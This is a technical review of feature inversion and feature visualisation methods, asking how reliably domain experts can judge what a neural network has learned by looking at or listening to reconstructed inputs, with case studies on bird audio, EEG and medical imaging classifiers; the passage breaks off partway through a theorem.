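# Judging What a Neural Network Has Learned by Inspecting Reconstructed Inputs: How Reliable Is the Human Eye and Ear?

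## How inputs are reconstructed from inside a network

Feature inversion is a family of methods for turning the activity inside a neural network back into something like the network's input, such as a picture for an image classifier, a stretch of sound for a speech recogniser, or a trace for a network that reads heart signals. The activity is a long list of numbers that nobody can read, but a radiologist can read an X-ray and an ornithologist can recognise a bird by ear. A reconstruction lets a domain expert, meaning someone skilled in reading the data but not necessarily in machine learning, look or listen and say what the network has kept, lost or learned. How far to trust that judgement depends first on how the reconstruction was made, because a full image needs far more detail than the numbers usually contain, and the rest has to come from another source.

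Researchers first used these methods mainly for interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026) notes that the main focus has since shifted. Many researchers now study inversion as an attack on privacy, asking whether someone who intercepts a network's internal numbers can recover the original photograph. The techniques overlap, but an attacker or a viewer wants a convincing picture, while an inspector needs to know which parts of the picture came from the network.

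### Layers, representations and pre-images

A neural network computes in steps called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for an input is that layer's *representation* of the input. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, takes in about 155,000 numbers (227 by 227 pixels in three colours). It outputs only 1,000, one per category, so it cannot preserve all the information in the image.

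Suppose the input is two samples of a recording, and a layer keeps only their sum. The inputs (3, 1), (1, 3), (2, 2), (4, 0) and (5, −1) all become 4. Each is a *pre-image* of 4, an input that yields that representation, and there are infinitely many more. Raising one sample and lowering the other by the same amount changes the input but not the representation. Such a change is an *invariance* of the layer. Two physically different inputs with the same representation, such as (3, 1) and (1, 3), are *metamers*, a term from the study of colour vision.

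Large networks behave the same way, and more so in deeper layers. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (2026) describes encoding as many-to-one, with deeper layers retaining meaning while losing appearance and spatial detail. *Readout Representation* (2025) defines feature inversion as finding the *set* of all inputs whose representations come closest to the target. Because nobody can inspect an infinite set, a method must pick one member, or blend several, to produce something a person can see or hear. The result is a *reconstruction*, and the methods below differ mostly in how they make that selection.

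### Optimisation from noise

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, set out the procedure that most later work starts from. Run a picture through the network and record its representation at the chosen layer. Put the picture aside and start again from random noise. Run the noise through the network, measure how far its representation lies from the recorded one, work out how a small change to each pixel would shrink that distance, and make the change. Repeat some hundreds of times. In symbols, the search is for

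$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; \ell(\Phi(x), \Phi_0) + \lambda R(x)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the representation of the candidate $x$, $\Phi_0$ is the recorded target, and $\ell$ measures the distance between them. The last term is the *regulariser*, which favours some pre-images over others, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly.

The two-sample layer shows why the last term is there. Without it, each step changes both samples by the same amount, so the difference between them stays fixed. A search that starts from noise at (0, 1) ends at (1.5, 2.5), and one that starts at (5, 0) ends at (4.5, −0.5). Both answers match the target perfectly, but the difference between the samples is left over from the noise. If the sum of the two squares is added as a regulariser with a very light weight, to favour small numbers, the search ends at (2, 2) from any starting point, whether the original was (3, 1),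 (1, 3) or (4, 0). An inspector who reported from that reconstruction that the recording held steady would be describing a property of the regulariser.

For images, Mahendran and Vedaldi used one term that keeps pixel values in a normal range and another, total variation, that penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. They wrote that their method "captures only the information contained in the representation itself", since it starts from noise and adds only a generic preference for natural-looking images. That preference matters more than their wording suggests, as (2, 2) shows. They did take seriously the fact that different images can fit the same representation, and printed five different reconstructions of one photograph from AlexNet's 1,000 final numbers, all practically equivalent in the network's representation.

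Later versions mainly change the preference. *Deep Image Prior* (2017) generates the candidate image with an untrained network, whose architecture alone makes some images easier to produce than others. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026), a study of decoding what people see from EEG, inverts representations under three priors of increasing strength: bare pixels, an untrained generator and a generator trained on photographs. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) sort regularisers by whether they push the result towards what people find meaningful, and trace earlier disagreements about the same kinds of network largely to the choice of regulariser. More generally, Shu (2026) notes in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* that the starting noise, the regulariser and the search path together select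 one input from a large class.

The procedure also works for sound. *On Using Backpropagation for Speech Texture Generation and Voice Conversion* (2017) reconstructed waveforms from the layers of a speech recogniser. Quality fell and audible artefacts appeared at deeper layers, but a listener could still recognise the speaker's gender from a late layer, even though the network was trained to transcribe words.

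### A trained decoder

The alternative to running a new search for each picture is to train a second network, called a decoder, to reconstruct pictures from their representations. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a decoder on a large number of photographs to predict each one from its representation, penalising the squared difference between the prediction and the original at every pixel. Training took a long time, but each reconstruction then took about five milliseconds, compared with the six seconds that Mahendran and Vedaldi had reported for a search.

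Squared error has a well-known consequence. When several inputs share a representation, the prediction with the lowest average penalty is their mean:

$$\hat{f}(\phi_0) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \phi = \phi_0]$$

Dosovitskiy and Brox call this the expected pre-image. Suppose we train a decoder for the two-sample layer on three copies of (3, 1) and one of (1, 3). All four inputs have the representation 4, so the decoder must give the same output for each. The best output is their average, (2.5, 1.5), an input that never occurred. In a photograph, this averaging appears as blur, because the mean is sharp where the candidate images agree and blurred where they differ. Blur therefore marks what the layer discarded, and Dosovitskiy and Brox take the amount of blur to correspond to the amount of invariance.

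A reconstruction can also look crisp because the decoder supplies detail it learned from its training data. If the training set had held only copies of (3, 1), the decoder would return a perfect (3, 1), even though the layer would have discarded just as much as before. Dosovitskiy and Brox saw this happen when they inverted HOG, a hand-designed summary of the directions of edges in an image, computed from greyscale pictures. The summaries held no colour, yet the decoder coloured sky, sea, grass and trees, quite often correctly. It left some areas grey, including people, and occasionally chose the wrong colour.

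Blur can also hide information the layer retained. In *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, Nash, Kushman and Williams (2018) trained a classifier on handwritten digits that had been shifted and rotated on a canvas. One version of the network pooled its responses over the whole canvas, which discarded the digit's position. The averaged reconstruction was a blur of the same digit overlaid in many places. Nash and colleagues then drew individual pre-images from a model of the full distribution, and these kept the original digit's style and tilt while its position varied. The blur reflected a real loss of information, but a viewer could not have told from it that only the position was missing.

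Dosovitskiy and Brox found that colours and the rough positions of objects survived to AlexNet's final layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the same upper layers look sharper but have lost both. Someone who saw only the sharper pictures would wrongly conclude that the network had discarded colour. When Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a red apple in a photograph to green and to blue, they could recover the colour precisely from the last layer. The decoder could not have supplied the blue from what it had learned about ordinary apples, so the information was in the representation. Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions lacked it because nothing in their search from noise required colour to be included.

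Researchers still use trained decoders. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained them on 115,000 photographs to compare two related image encoders, SigLIP and SigLIP2. They took the quality of the reconstruction as a direct measure of how much information each encoder preserves. Reconstructions from SigLIP2, whose training included tasks such as captioning and filling in masked regions, were better. A poor reconstruction is weaker evidence about an encoder than a good one, because the decoder may be at fault. Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) state in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* that the images reflect the representation if the decoders are powerful enough. They also found that pixel error can differ from visual judgment. Their reconstructions from the late stages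 of an object detector had a larger pixel error than a structureless grey average of the whole dataset, yet plainly showed particular objects.

### A decoder with a generative prior

Averages of the possible inputs look bad, so most recent decoders use a generator, typically a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise step by step into plausible images or sounds. The generator's *generative prior* is what it has learned about plausible outputs. The representation guides the generator, and the prior fills in whatever the representation leaves open. Each run produces one sharp candidate out of many possible ones, and running it again with new noise produces another.

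For the two-sample layer, a perfect decoder of this kind, trained on the same four inputs, would return (3, 1) three-quarters of the time and (1, 3) the rest of the time. When the original was (3, 1), the answer (1, 3) is sharp but wrong. It doesn't look wrong, because it is a real input from the training set and running it back through the layer gives exactly 4. The blurred (2.5, 1.5) at least looked unlike any recorded input. It is also closer to the original on average, with a mean squared error of 1.5 over the four inputs, compared with 3 for the sharp decoder.

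Perera and colleagues found the same trade-off in photographs. When they started their generator from the predicted average alone, with no randomness, the images scored best of all the variants on pixel accuracy and worst on every other measure they reported, including realism. They reasonably chose the realistic version because they wanted images that people and other vision models could act on, but an inspector might prefer the more pixel-accurate one.

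Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), in *FeatInv*, look for a natural image whose representation matches the original's, and state that they are not trying to recover the original itself. They check the match by feeding the generated image back into the network. ConvNeXt, a modern classifier, gave the generated image and the original the same top category 76% of the time. That is a good match by the standards of the field, but the categories still differed in about a quarter of cases. Even a perfect score would only have shown that the generated image was a pre-image, as (1, 3) is.

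Running these decoders many times yields more information than running them once. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, drew repeated samples from a single representation and compared them. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) used their tool and took qualities common to all the samples to be in the representation, and qualities that vary to be absent from it. Inferring that a varying quality is absent is fairly safe, provided the decoder makes proper use of what it receives. Inferring that a common quality is present is less safe, because the quality may come from the decoder's training data. Suppose a layer outputs only the sum of two numbers, and the samples are (3, 1) and (1, 3). Their common sum of 4 comes from the layer, but the fact that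 both consist of a 3 and a 1 comes entirely from the training data, since the layer would also have given 4 for (2, 2).

In *How Much Audio Is Left In An Embedding?*, Glytsos and McFee (2026) rebuilt five-second music clips from the representations of several audio networks, starting from the same pretrained music generator each time. They then searched 26,367 clips for the one nearest to each reconstruction. This found the true source 0.4% of the time for VGGish, an older sound classifier, and 89% of the time for EnCodec, a network trained to compress audio and play it back. An automatic tagger still gave the VGGish reconstructions and their sources about 73% of the same descriptive tags, though it is hard to say how impressive that is because the paper reports no tag overlap for unrelated clips. Glytsos and McFee suggest that such reconstructions may miss the exact pitch and timing while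 keeping the texture and the mix of instruments. A listener would hear competent music of roughly the right sort, but could not tell by ear which notes came from the classifier's representation and which came from the generator.

Visible change may be a poor guide to how much information is lost. Nash and colleagues estimated how much information each layer of their classifiers retained. By far the biggest drop came between the first two layers, where their samples still looked much like the originals. The samples became visibly more varied only in later layers. The researchers suspect that people underestimate how much information is in fine pixel detail.

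### Synthesis from a chosen unit or output

The methods described so far start with a particular input and try to recover it. *Feature visualisation* starts with a part of the network, such as a single unit in a middle layer or the output for "school bus", and synthesises an input that activates it as strongly as possible. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to compute how the unit's activation changes with each pixel, adjust the image slightly in the direction that increases it, and repeat. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) treats feature visualisation and inversion as one regularised problem in which only the quantity to optimise differs.

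In the two-sample layer, the only unit computes the sum. Maximising this sum alone drives both samples towards infinity, so a regulariser is needed to limit them. Subtracting the sum of the squared samples with a weight of 0.25 makes (2, 2) the best input, while a weight of 0.1 makes it (5, 5). The unit weights both samples equally, but their size depends on the regulariser.

Newer versions also use generators. *DEXTER* (2025) adjusts the words of a text prompt until the image generator Stable Diffusion produces a picture that strongly activates the chosen unit. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies the technique to units inside diffusion models and starts the search from an image already steered towards the target feature. The resulting pictures are easier to recognise than older ones, partly because the search is now largely confined to recognisable pictures.

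Rathjens and colleagues distinguish the two families by purpose. Synthesis shows the kind of input a unit responds to most, and inversion shows what a layer retained of a particular input. The two also differ in how an inspector can check the results. With inversion, the inspector can compare the reconstruction with the original and count the errors. A synthesised image has no original, so if an expert says that it looks like a wing or a lesion, the only way to check is to run further experiments on the network.

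### What an inspector may be asked

People use reconstructions to find out what information a representation retains, what it discards, which of the retained information affects the model's output, and whether the model has a fault. These are different questions, but people often don't separate them.

The two-sample layer retains the sum and discards the difference. We can't tell from its output of 4 whether the model uses the sum or whether losing the difference is a fault. If the later layers multiply the sum by zero, the model does not use it, however faithfully a decoder recovers it. Losing the difference is fatal if the network's job is to tell rising sounds from falling ones, but it is harmless, and may even be good design, if the job is to measure loudness. Reconstructions bear most directly on what a layer retains and loses. Whether the model uses that information depends on the rest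 of the network, and judging whether a loss is a fault requires a view of what the network is for, which a domain expert should be able to help with.

Other methods address these questions without anyone inspecting a reconstruction. *Attribution* scores how much each part of one input contributed to the output. If the output is the sum, a simple attribution method credits 3 to the first sample of (3, 1) and 1 to the second. *Probing* trains a small classifier on the representation to test whether a named property can be read from it. A probe given only the number 4 and asked which sample came first could do no better than always answer (3, 1), and would be right in three cases out of four for reasons unrelated to the layer. *Erasure* removes a named property from the representation and measures how the model's performance changes, so unlike probing, it gives evidence about whether the model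 uses that property. Shu distinguishes these kinds of evidence, remarking that "decodability does not establish model use" and that an inverted image is not itself an intervention on the network. Likewise, recognising the speaker's sex or the colour of an apple in a reconstruction shows, at best, that the information could be recovered from the representation.

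## The case for expert inspection

People who record birds in the field test a new microphone by playing back a recording and listening for enough detail to identify the bird. In *Reading the Robot Mind*, a paper for the 2023 BirdCLEF contest in recognising birds by sound, Nussbaum proposes a similar test for neural networks, which turns the numbers at each layer back into sound and plays them to a bird expert. The expert can hear where in the network the call becomes unrecognisable, and doesn't need to know what a layer is. Programmers often look at pictures of a network's filters instead, but Nussbaum points out that an expert who is not a programmer will struggle to read those.

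Experts also know about things the labels leave out. The only useful label on each recording used to train a bird classifier is the name of the species, but an expert can also pick out crickets, people talking and many birds outside the training set. Similarly, a chest X-ray with the label "abnormal" may have been taken at the bedside because the patient was too ill to stand, and a radiologist may be able to tell this from the position of the collarbones. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) add social scientists to the panel. Some of what a classifier picks up comes from how people live and how hospitals treat them, and a clinician working alone may mistake it for biology.

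Inspection also works without a hypothesis, whereas probing can test only for a property that someone has already thought of and labelled. Attribution doesn't need a hypothesis either, but Lang and colleagues object that its heat maps show where the important pixels are, but not what matters about them. A bright patch over a mole could mean that the model uses the mole's colour, texture or size. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues add in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* that many of the features a dermatologist would name overlap in the same spot, and that others, such as the tint of the whole photograph, have no location. Their work also has a practical motive. Its lead author says in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), a University of Washington account of the work, that classifiers are becoming popular in research and in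 clinics, while nobody understands well which features of an image influence their predictions.

### Listening to a bird classifier

The BirdCLEF task was to identify East African bird species in continuous field audio, using short recordings uploaded by volunteers as training data. Nussbaum cut 16,941 recordings into 147,248 five-second segments and turned each into a spectrogram, a picture of sound with time on the horizontal axis and pitch on the vertical. Each spectrogram was 313 columns wide and only 32 rows high. The expert's first job, before any network exists, is to listen to sound rebuilt from the spectrogram and check that the bird is still identifiable.

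The network is a simple convolutional one. Each of its seven convolutional layers slides a set of small filters over the picture, and a filter responds strongly wherever the picture resembles its pattern. Between some of these layers, a max-pooling step divides the picture into small blocks and keeps only the largest value in each. After the last convolution, another layer reduces 159,744 values to 128, and a final layer turns those into a score for each species. After about eight and a half hours of training, the network correctly classified 78% of the training segments by species and 71% of the validation segments, which it had not trained on.

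To work backwards, Nussbaum uses each filter rather like a rubber stamp. The stamp of a first-layer filter is the filter's own pattern of weights. The stamp of a deeper filter is a weighted sum of the stamps from the layer before, so it is larger and more elaborate. The reconstruction from a layer is the sum of all its stamps, each placed where its filter responded and scaled by the strength of the response. In slightly simplified notation,

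$$\hat{x}_l(p) = \sum_n \sum_q O_{l,n}(q)\, P_{l,n}(p-q)$$

where $O_{l,n}(q)$ is the response of filter $n$ in layer $l$ at position $q$, and $P_{l,n}$ is that filter's stamp. For the last two layers, the method first multiplies the values back through the layer's weights and then stamps as before. There is no search, no regulariser and no trained decoder, so the method is cheap and adds no knowledge of what birds sound like.

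Nussbaum played back reconstructions of the same segment from several layers. From the second convolutional layer, a listener could make out a bird call. The third, which follows a max-pooling step, gave only a very noisy signal with some bursts and changes of frequency, and nobody could have recognised it as a bird call. The 128 numbers near the end of the network produced similar noise. The reconstructed spectrograms also blurred at the third layer, and again at the last convolutional layer, which follows another pooling step.

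The system can also run backwards without any recording. Nussbaum set the output for one species to 1 and all the others to 0, to hear what the network had learned about that bird's sound. The loudest band of frequencies was correct, and the result kept some of the rhythm. But many other frequencies were about as loud, the timing was smeared, and the result didn't sound like a bird.

Nussbaum concludes that the network discards a lot of information that an expert would use to classify birds. To address this, Nussbaum suggests pooling less across frequency or time, shrinking the data in some other way, and training the network on everyday sounds as well as birds.

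### What the noise can mean

The network computes its scores from those 128 numbers and identifies the right species 71% of the time. The numbers must contain enough information to identify most of the segments, even though a listener hears nothing identifiable in their reconstruction. Either the reconstruction lost that information, or the network identifies birds by cues that the listener doesn't recognise as birdsong, or both.

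The stamping method can lose information. Suppose a layer has two filters, one that adds two samples of a recording together and one that copies the first sample. For the rising input (1, 3), the responses are 4 and 1. The input is easy to recover from these, since the first sample is 1 and the second is 4 − 1 = 3. Stamping instead gives 4 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, 0) = (5, 4), which falls. The layer has kept all the information, but a listener would report that it had turned a rise into a fall. The two filters overlap, so the method counts the first sample twice. Filters in trained networks usually overlap too, and Nussbaum's formulas for the stamps also ignore the steps that set negative responses to zero.

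A recognisable call is much better evidence than noise here. The method contains no information about birdsong, so the call it produced from the second layer must have come from the representation.

The way Nussbaum split the data also gives some reason to suspect that the network used unfamiliar cues. Nussbaum assigned five-second segments to training and validation at random, and each recording had produced almost nine segments on average, so most validation segments came from recordings that the network had also trained on. The network could have scored well partly by recognising the recording, from the hum of a particular microphone or the insects at a particular site, which an expert would rightly hear as noise. Nobody has checked whether it did. If it did, the 71% overstates how well it would do on new recordings, and the expert who heard no bird would have noticed something important.

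Even with a better split, a classifier only has to distinguish the species it was trained on. This one never had to distinguish a bird from a cricket, so its training didn't require it to keep the features that make a call sound like a bird. It is therefore unsurprising that the sound made from a forced output was unrecognisable.

Further experiments could separate these explanations, such as training a decoder on the third layer to see whether the calls come back, or reducing the pooling across frequency to see whether accuracy improves. Nussbaum reports neither. The paper thanks one bird identification expert for explaining what experts look for, but it doesn't report any trial with experts, describe anyone listening without knowing which layer was playing, or count how often a listener named the right bird. It clearly proposes how experts could inspect a network and gives one worked demonstration.

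### Noticing things nobody had asked about

Schirrmeister and Ball (2025), in *New avenues for understanding what deep networks learn from EEG*, avoid the problem of lossy reconstruction by using an invertible network, which is built so that one can compute the input exactly from the output. Its main component splits the input into two parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and computes

$$y_1 = x_1 + f(x_2), \qquad y_2 = x_2$$

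where $f$ is a small neural network. Since $x_2$ comes through unchanged, one can compute $f(x_2)$ again and subtract it. If $f$ squares its input, (3, 1) becomes (4, 1), and 4 − 1² gives back the 3. Every representation has exactly one pre-image, which leaves nothing for a regulariser or a generative prior to fill in.

The network was trained to tell normal from pathological EEG, the electrical activity of the brain measured at the scalp. Schirrmeister and Ball shortened 2,993 hospital recordings and cut them into two-second windows from 21 electrodes. The network was right 85.5% of the time, close to the 86.2% of the best conventional network they compared it with. In training, it learned a bell-shaped distribution of representations for each class. Running the centre of each distribution backwards through the network gives a *prototype*, a two-second trace that represents the class.

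Much of what the prototypes showed was already well known. The healthy prototype had a stronger alpha rhythm, a regular wave of around ten cycles per second, at the back of the head. When Schirrmeister and Ball made prototypes for one electrode at a time, the pathological ones had large slow waves at the temples, a familiar sign of disease. They did not expect to find that the average signal level at the forehead differed clearly between the two classes. This suggested a difference in activity slower than half a cycle per second, which earlier visualisations had not shown.

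Schirrmeister and Ball then tested this without relying on the pictures, by removing everything faster than 0.5 cycles per second from the recordings and training a new network on what was left. It was still right 75.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A much simpler statistical model, using three numbers per electrode, did equally well. Measuring the signals directly showed more of this slow activity at the forehead in healthy recordings and more at the temples in pathological ones. They say they would probably not have run this analysis without the visualisations. They tentatively suggest that patients with some illnesses move their eyes less. If so, the network had learned a real difference between the groups that has little to do with brain waves.

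This is good evidence that inspection can reveal something nobody thought to test for. However, we learn more about EEG than about the original network, because the new network's success shows that slow activity is informative but not whether the original network relied on it.

Exact inversion doesn't prevent misreading either. A prototype shows everything typical of a class at once, and Schirrmeister and Ball warn that an alpha rhythm at one electrode may not be predictive by itself. To see how much of the network's behaviour visible patterns could explain, they trained a second, very small network to imitate it using only 64 drawable patterns. The small network agreed with the large one on 88.8% of test cases. The two networks had accuracies of 85.5% and 82.6%, so they would agree about 73% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated. The patterns therefore seem to capture much, but not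 all, of what the large network does. The researchers inspected the prototypes themselves and report no separate panel of EEG readers.

Almost anyone is a domain expert on everyday photographs, and Rathjens and colleagues also interpreted their own reconstructions. Their method, modular feature inversion, is a current version of the trained decoder. Separate decoders from every stage of a network to the original image need a lot of training, so they train a small decoder from each stage to the one before it and run these in sequence. For DETR, a network that finds objects in photographs, this reduced the decoders' total size from 358 million parameters to 96 million. They compared DETR with ViT, an image classifier that processes a picture as a grid of patches.

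The first reconstructions by Rathjens and colleagues suggested that ViT and DETR process colour differently, so they recoloured objects in photographs to check. The false colours remained in reconstructions from ViT but faded at deeper stages in those from DETR, until a green stop sign and a blue bus both came out red and a grey giraffe came out yellow. These reconstructions suggested that DETR discards colour, in which case recolouring should not harm its performance. When the researchers tested both networks on recoloured images, DETR did as well as before, as predicted, while ViT became less accurate.

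Rathjens and colleagues also conclude that DETR shifts objects towards their typical colours, which is harder to establish. The red of the bus could have come from the decoder, as the colours of sky and grass did in Dosovitskiy and Brox's reconstructions. The bus still turned red when Rathjens and colleagues repeated the test with decoders trained on other measures of image similarity, but they replaced only the module that produces the final pixels. A decoder trained on the same photographs could also learn the same typical colours whichever measure was used.

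A second prediction did less well. When they replaced some of ViT's internal numbers with noise, the damage in the reconstruction stayed in the corresponding patches. They inferred that the patches exchange little information and that ViT might not need this exchange much. When they switched it off and retrained the network, accuracy reached about 70%, compared with about 85% with the exchange left on. They count the 70% as support, but losing 15 percentage points after long retraining suggests that the exchange matters quite a lot.

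Rathjens and colleagues also counted how often the reconstructions showed signs of DETR's mistakes. They examined 100 objects that DETR had missed and 100 that it had wrongly reported, expecting missed objects to fade from stage to stage and falsely detected ones to gradually take shape. They found the expected pattern in 92 of the misses and 97 of the false detections. These figures aren't accuracy rates, because the sample included no correct detections for comparison. If most correctly detected objects also faded, fading would not explain the misses. Whoever judged the images must also have known which kind of mistake each one was, since that determined what to look for. The researchers themselves say that reliable conclusions usually need further quantitative analysis.

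### Physicians and counterfactual images

The studies that have involved physicians most closely use *counterfactual images*, which are altered inputs rather than reconstructions of internal activity. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, which works with retinal scans, defines them as artificial images with minimal, realistic changes to an input that make a classifier switch its decision. For example, a classifier might call a pair of samples "loud" when their sum is over 5. It calls (3, 1) quiet, and (3, 3) is a counterfactual because raising the second sample changes the answer. Making this counterfactual doesn't require recovering the samples from their sum. Counterfactuals can show what influences a model's output, but not what a layer retains. They are relevant to reconstructions because they show how well experts can describe machine-made images and what it takes to check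 those descriptions.

DeGrave and colleagues audited five classifiers, two of them smartphone apps, that separate melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. For each classifier, they trained generators to produce two versions of a photograph, one that the classifier would call benign and one that it would call malignant. Two board-certified dermatologists, both co-authors of the study, compared 960 such pairs, covering 192 lesions for each classifier. The pairs appeared in random order, with the classifiers mixed together, and the dermatologists did not know which version was which. For each pair, they said which image looked more like melanoma and described what differed, at first in their own words. After each had done 100 pairs, the team grouped the descriptions into a list to speed up the rest, but the dermatologists could still add new ones.

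For every classifier, the dermatologists noted darker pigment in the lesion more often than any other difference. Darker pigment usually made the classifier more likely to predict melanoma, as it would a dermatologist. The exception was ModelDerm, an academic classifier that had never trained on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. In those images, it treated darker pigment as a sign that the lesion was benign. The dermatologists also found that some predictions depended on features that should probably not matter, including hair and skin texture around the lesion and a pink tint over the whole picture. In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin was associated with malignant predictions, most prominently for a classifier trained only on light skin. The generator may not have separated skin tone from lighting, so the images could not show which one affected the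 predictions, though either would be worrying. The final publication, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023), likewise reports that the classifiers relied on both medically meaningful and undesirable features.

DeGrave and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each dermatologist agreed with each classifier about which image looked more malignant. Kappa is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The main text doesn't report how well the two dermatologists agreed with each other about what had changed. The score for each feature is an average over both dermatologists, so a feature would score 50% whether one saw it in every pair and the other in none, or both saw it in the same half of the pairs.

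A classifier's agreement with dermatologists was also a poor guide to its quality. Scanoma, one of the apps, agreed with them most, although other classifiers were more accurate. An expert who approved a model because it seemed to classify images in a familiar way could easily approve a less accurate one.

DeGrave and colleagues checked one finding, the effect of colour, without using a generator. They shifted the colours of 20,260 images by computer and recorded how the predictions changed. Making the images pinker shifted predictions towards benign for one classifier, DeepDerm, and towards malignant for another, Scanoma, as the dermatologists' descriptions had implied. This strongly confirms the finding about colour. The researchers also take it as support for the findings about other features, but colour is unusually easy to change by itself. They had no reliable way to add or remove an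 irregular pigment network, for example, without changing anything else.

Lang and colleagues, at Google, used a generator called StylEx, which is designed to separate the features that influence a classifier and has many internal settings that each alter one aspect of an image. The researchers searched for the settings that most changed the classifier's prediction, then showed experts the same image with one of these turned up or down. A single change is easier to interpret than several at once. The study covered eight prediction tasks using photographs of the outer eye and retina, and chest X-rays. For each kind of image, one clinical specialist (an ophthalmologist for the eyes and a cardiothoracic radiologist for the X-rays) worked with engineers and social scientists. They reached their interpretations through discussion and consensus, and the main text does not report how closely they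 agreed beforehand.

Any specialist would expect some of the features, such as the spoke-shaped opacities of a cataract, and finding them was a useful test of the method. Other features pointed to faults. A classifier that predicted low haemoglobin from photographs of the eye was more likely to do so when the person wore thicker eyeliner. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and the panel suspected that the classifier was using make-up as a sign of sex and age. The data gave this some support, since more eyeliner also made the classifier more likely to predict that the person was female. Researchers would probably not have thought to train a probe for eyeliner in advance.

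The exposure of a chest X-ray also affected whether a classifier labeled it abnormal. The panel thought this might be because hospitals often use portable machines for sicker patients, and the exposure of those images varies more. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect, linking abnormal predictions to overexposed images in the results section but to underexposed ones in the abstract.

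The panel could usually find an explanation even when a result was the opposite of what they expected. A pale ring around the cornea and high blood sugar both become more common with age, but the classifier associated the ring with lower blood sugar. The panel suggested that the sickest older patients had already left the screening programme that supplied the photographs. When the position of the collarbones affected predictions of race in the opposite way to what they expected, they suggested an imbalance in the training data. Lang and colleagues present these explanations as hypotheses for further study, and they may well be right. But experts who can explain a result in either direction are less likely to notice when it is mistaken.

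The animations made the change in the image visible, but Lang and colleagues report that for some features the experts could not clearly describe what had changed or why it might matter. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their own audit, since dermatologists described the differences in human terms and could have missed patterns peculiar to the classifiers.

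## The case that inspection cannot establish what a network does

An expert could describe a machine-made picture perfectly and still learn little about how the network treats real data. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) argue this in detail for feature visualisation in *Don't trust your eyes*. If the picture synthesised for the output "cat" is full of fur and pointed ears, a viewer will naturally conclude that the network uses fur and ears to recognise cats in photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether that conclusion is reliable for an ordinary network, then worked out the conditions under which anyone could guarantee it.

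### Comparing routes through the network

If a visualisation shows what the network detects in photographs of cats, it should activate much the same units as those photographs, both at the output and in earlier layers. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on an unmodified copy of Inception-V1, an image classifier used in much of the early work on visualisation. They chose units in the last layer because each has the known function of recognising one class. They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualisations of each with a standard method, and left out photographs that the network misclassified.

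At each layer, they compared the activations from pairs of images using Spearman's rank correlation, which is high when the units that respond most to one image also respond most to the other. Any two images have something in common, so the raw correlation means little by itself. They therefore rescaled it against two benchmarks:

$$s = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

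Here $r_{\text{same}}$ is the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{diff}}$ is the average for photographs of different classes, and $r_{\text{vis}}$ is the average between a photograph and a visualisation of the same class. If these were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.32 at some layer, the score would be 0.1. A score of 1 means the visualisation resembles a photograph of its class as closely as another photograph of that class does, while a score of 0 means it resembles the photograph no more than a photograph of a different class does.

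The score was close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the layers. In many of those layers, photographs of cats had no more in common with visualisations of cats than with photographs of pizzas. The score rose in the last third, as expected, because the method pushes the final unit's activation as high as it can. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

Geirhos and colleagues object that the score stayed low in layers where earlier researchers had described units that respond to parts of objects. They argue that a picture that explains how the network recognises cats ought to activate the units for parts of cats. They accept that a low score in the earliest layers would not matter much, because those layers respond to features such as edges, and a line drawing of a cat would also differ from a photograph there.

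A reviewer suggested that the visualisations might score badly only because they differ from the photographs the network trained on, so Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the benchmarks with two other collections of photographs, one of which contained only objects outside the network's 1,000 categories. Two photographs of the same unfamiliar kind of object still produced much more similar activations than a visualisation and a photograph of the same class did, except in the last few layers. A moderate difference from the training photographs therefore can't explain the result, though visualisations may differ from them much more than any other photograph does.

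Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". That conclusion is rather broad for an experiment with one network, ten classes and one method. The result shows that the synthesised picture reaches the output through a different mix of units than photographs do. The network may still use ears and fur to recognise cats in photographs, but the visualisation is no longer good evidence that it does.

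Passing the check would not prove a visualisation reliable either. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. The visualisation of a unit that responds only to the grass could realistically show a cow in a field. The picture would activate the same units as the photographs, but a viewer would wrongly call the unit a cow detector.

### What the strongest response leaves open

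The second part of the argument is a theorem about any unit whose response $f(x)$ to an input $x$ lies between 0 and 1. Geirhos and colleagues assume that visualisation works perfectly and finds the inputs with the strongest and weakest responses, along with the responses themselves:

$$V(f) = (x_{\min},\ x_{\max},\ f_{\min},\ f_{\max})$$

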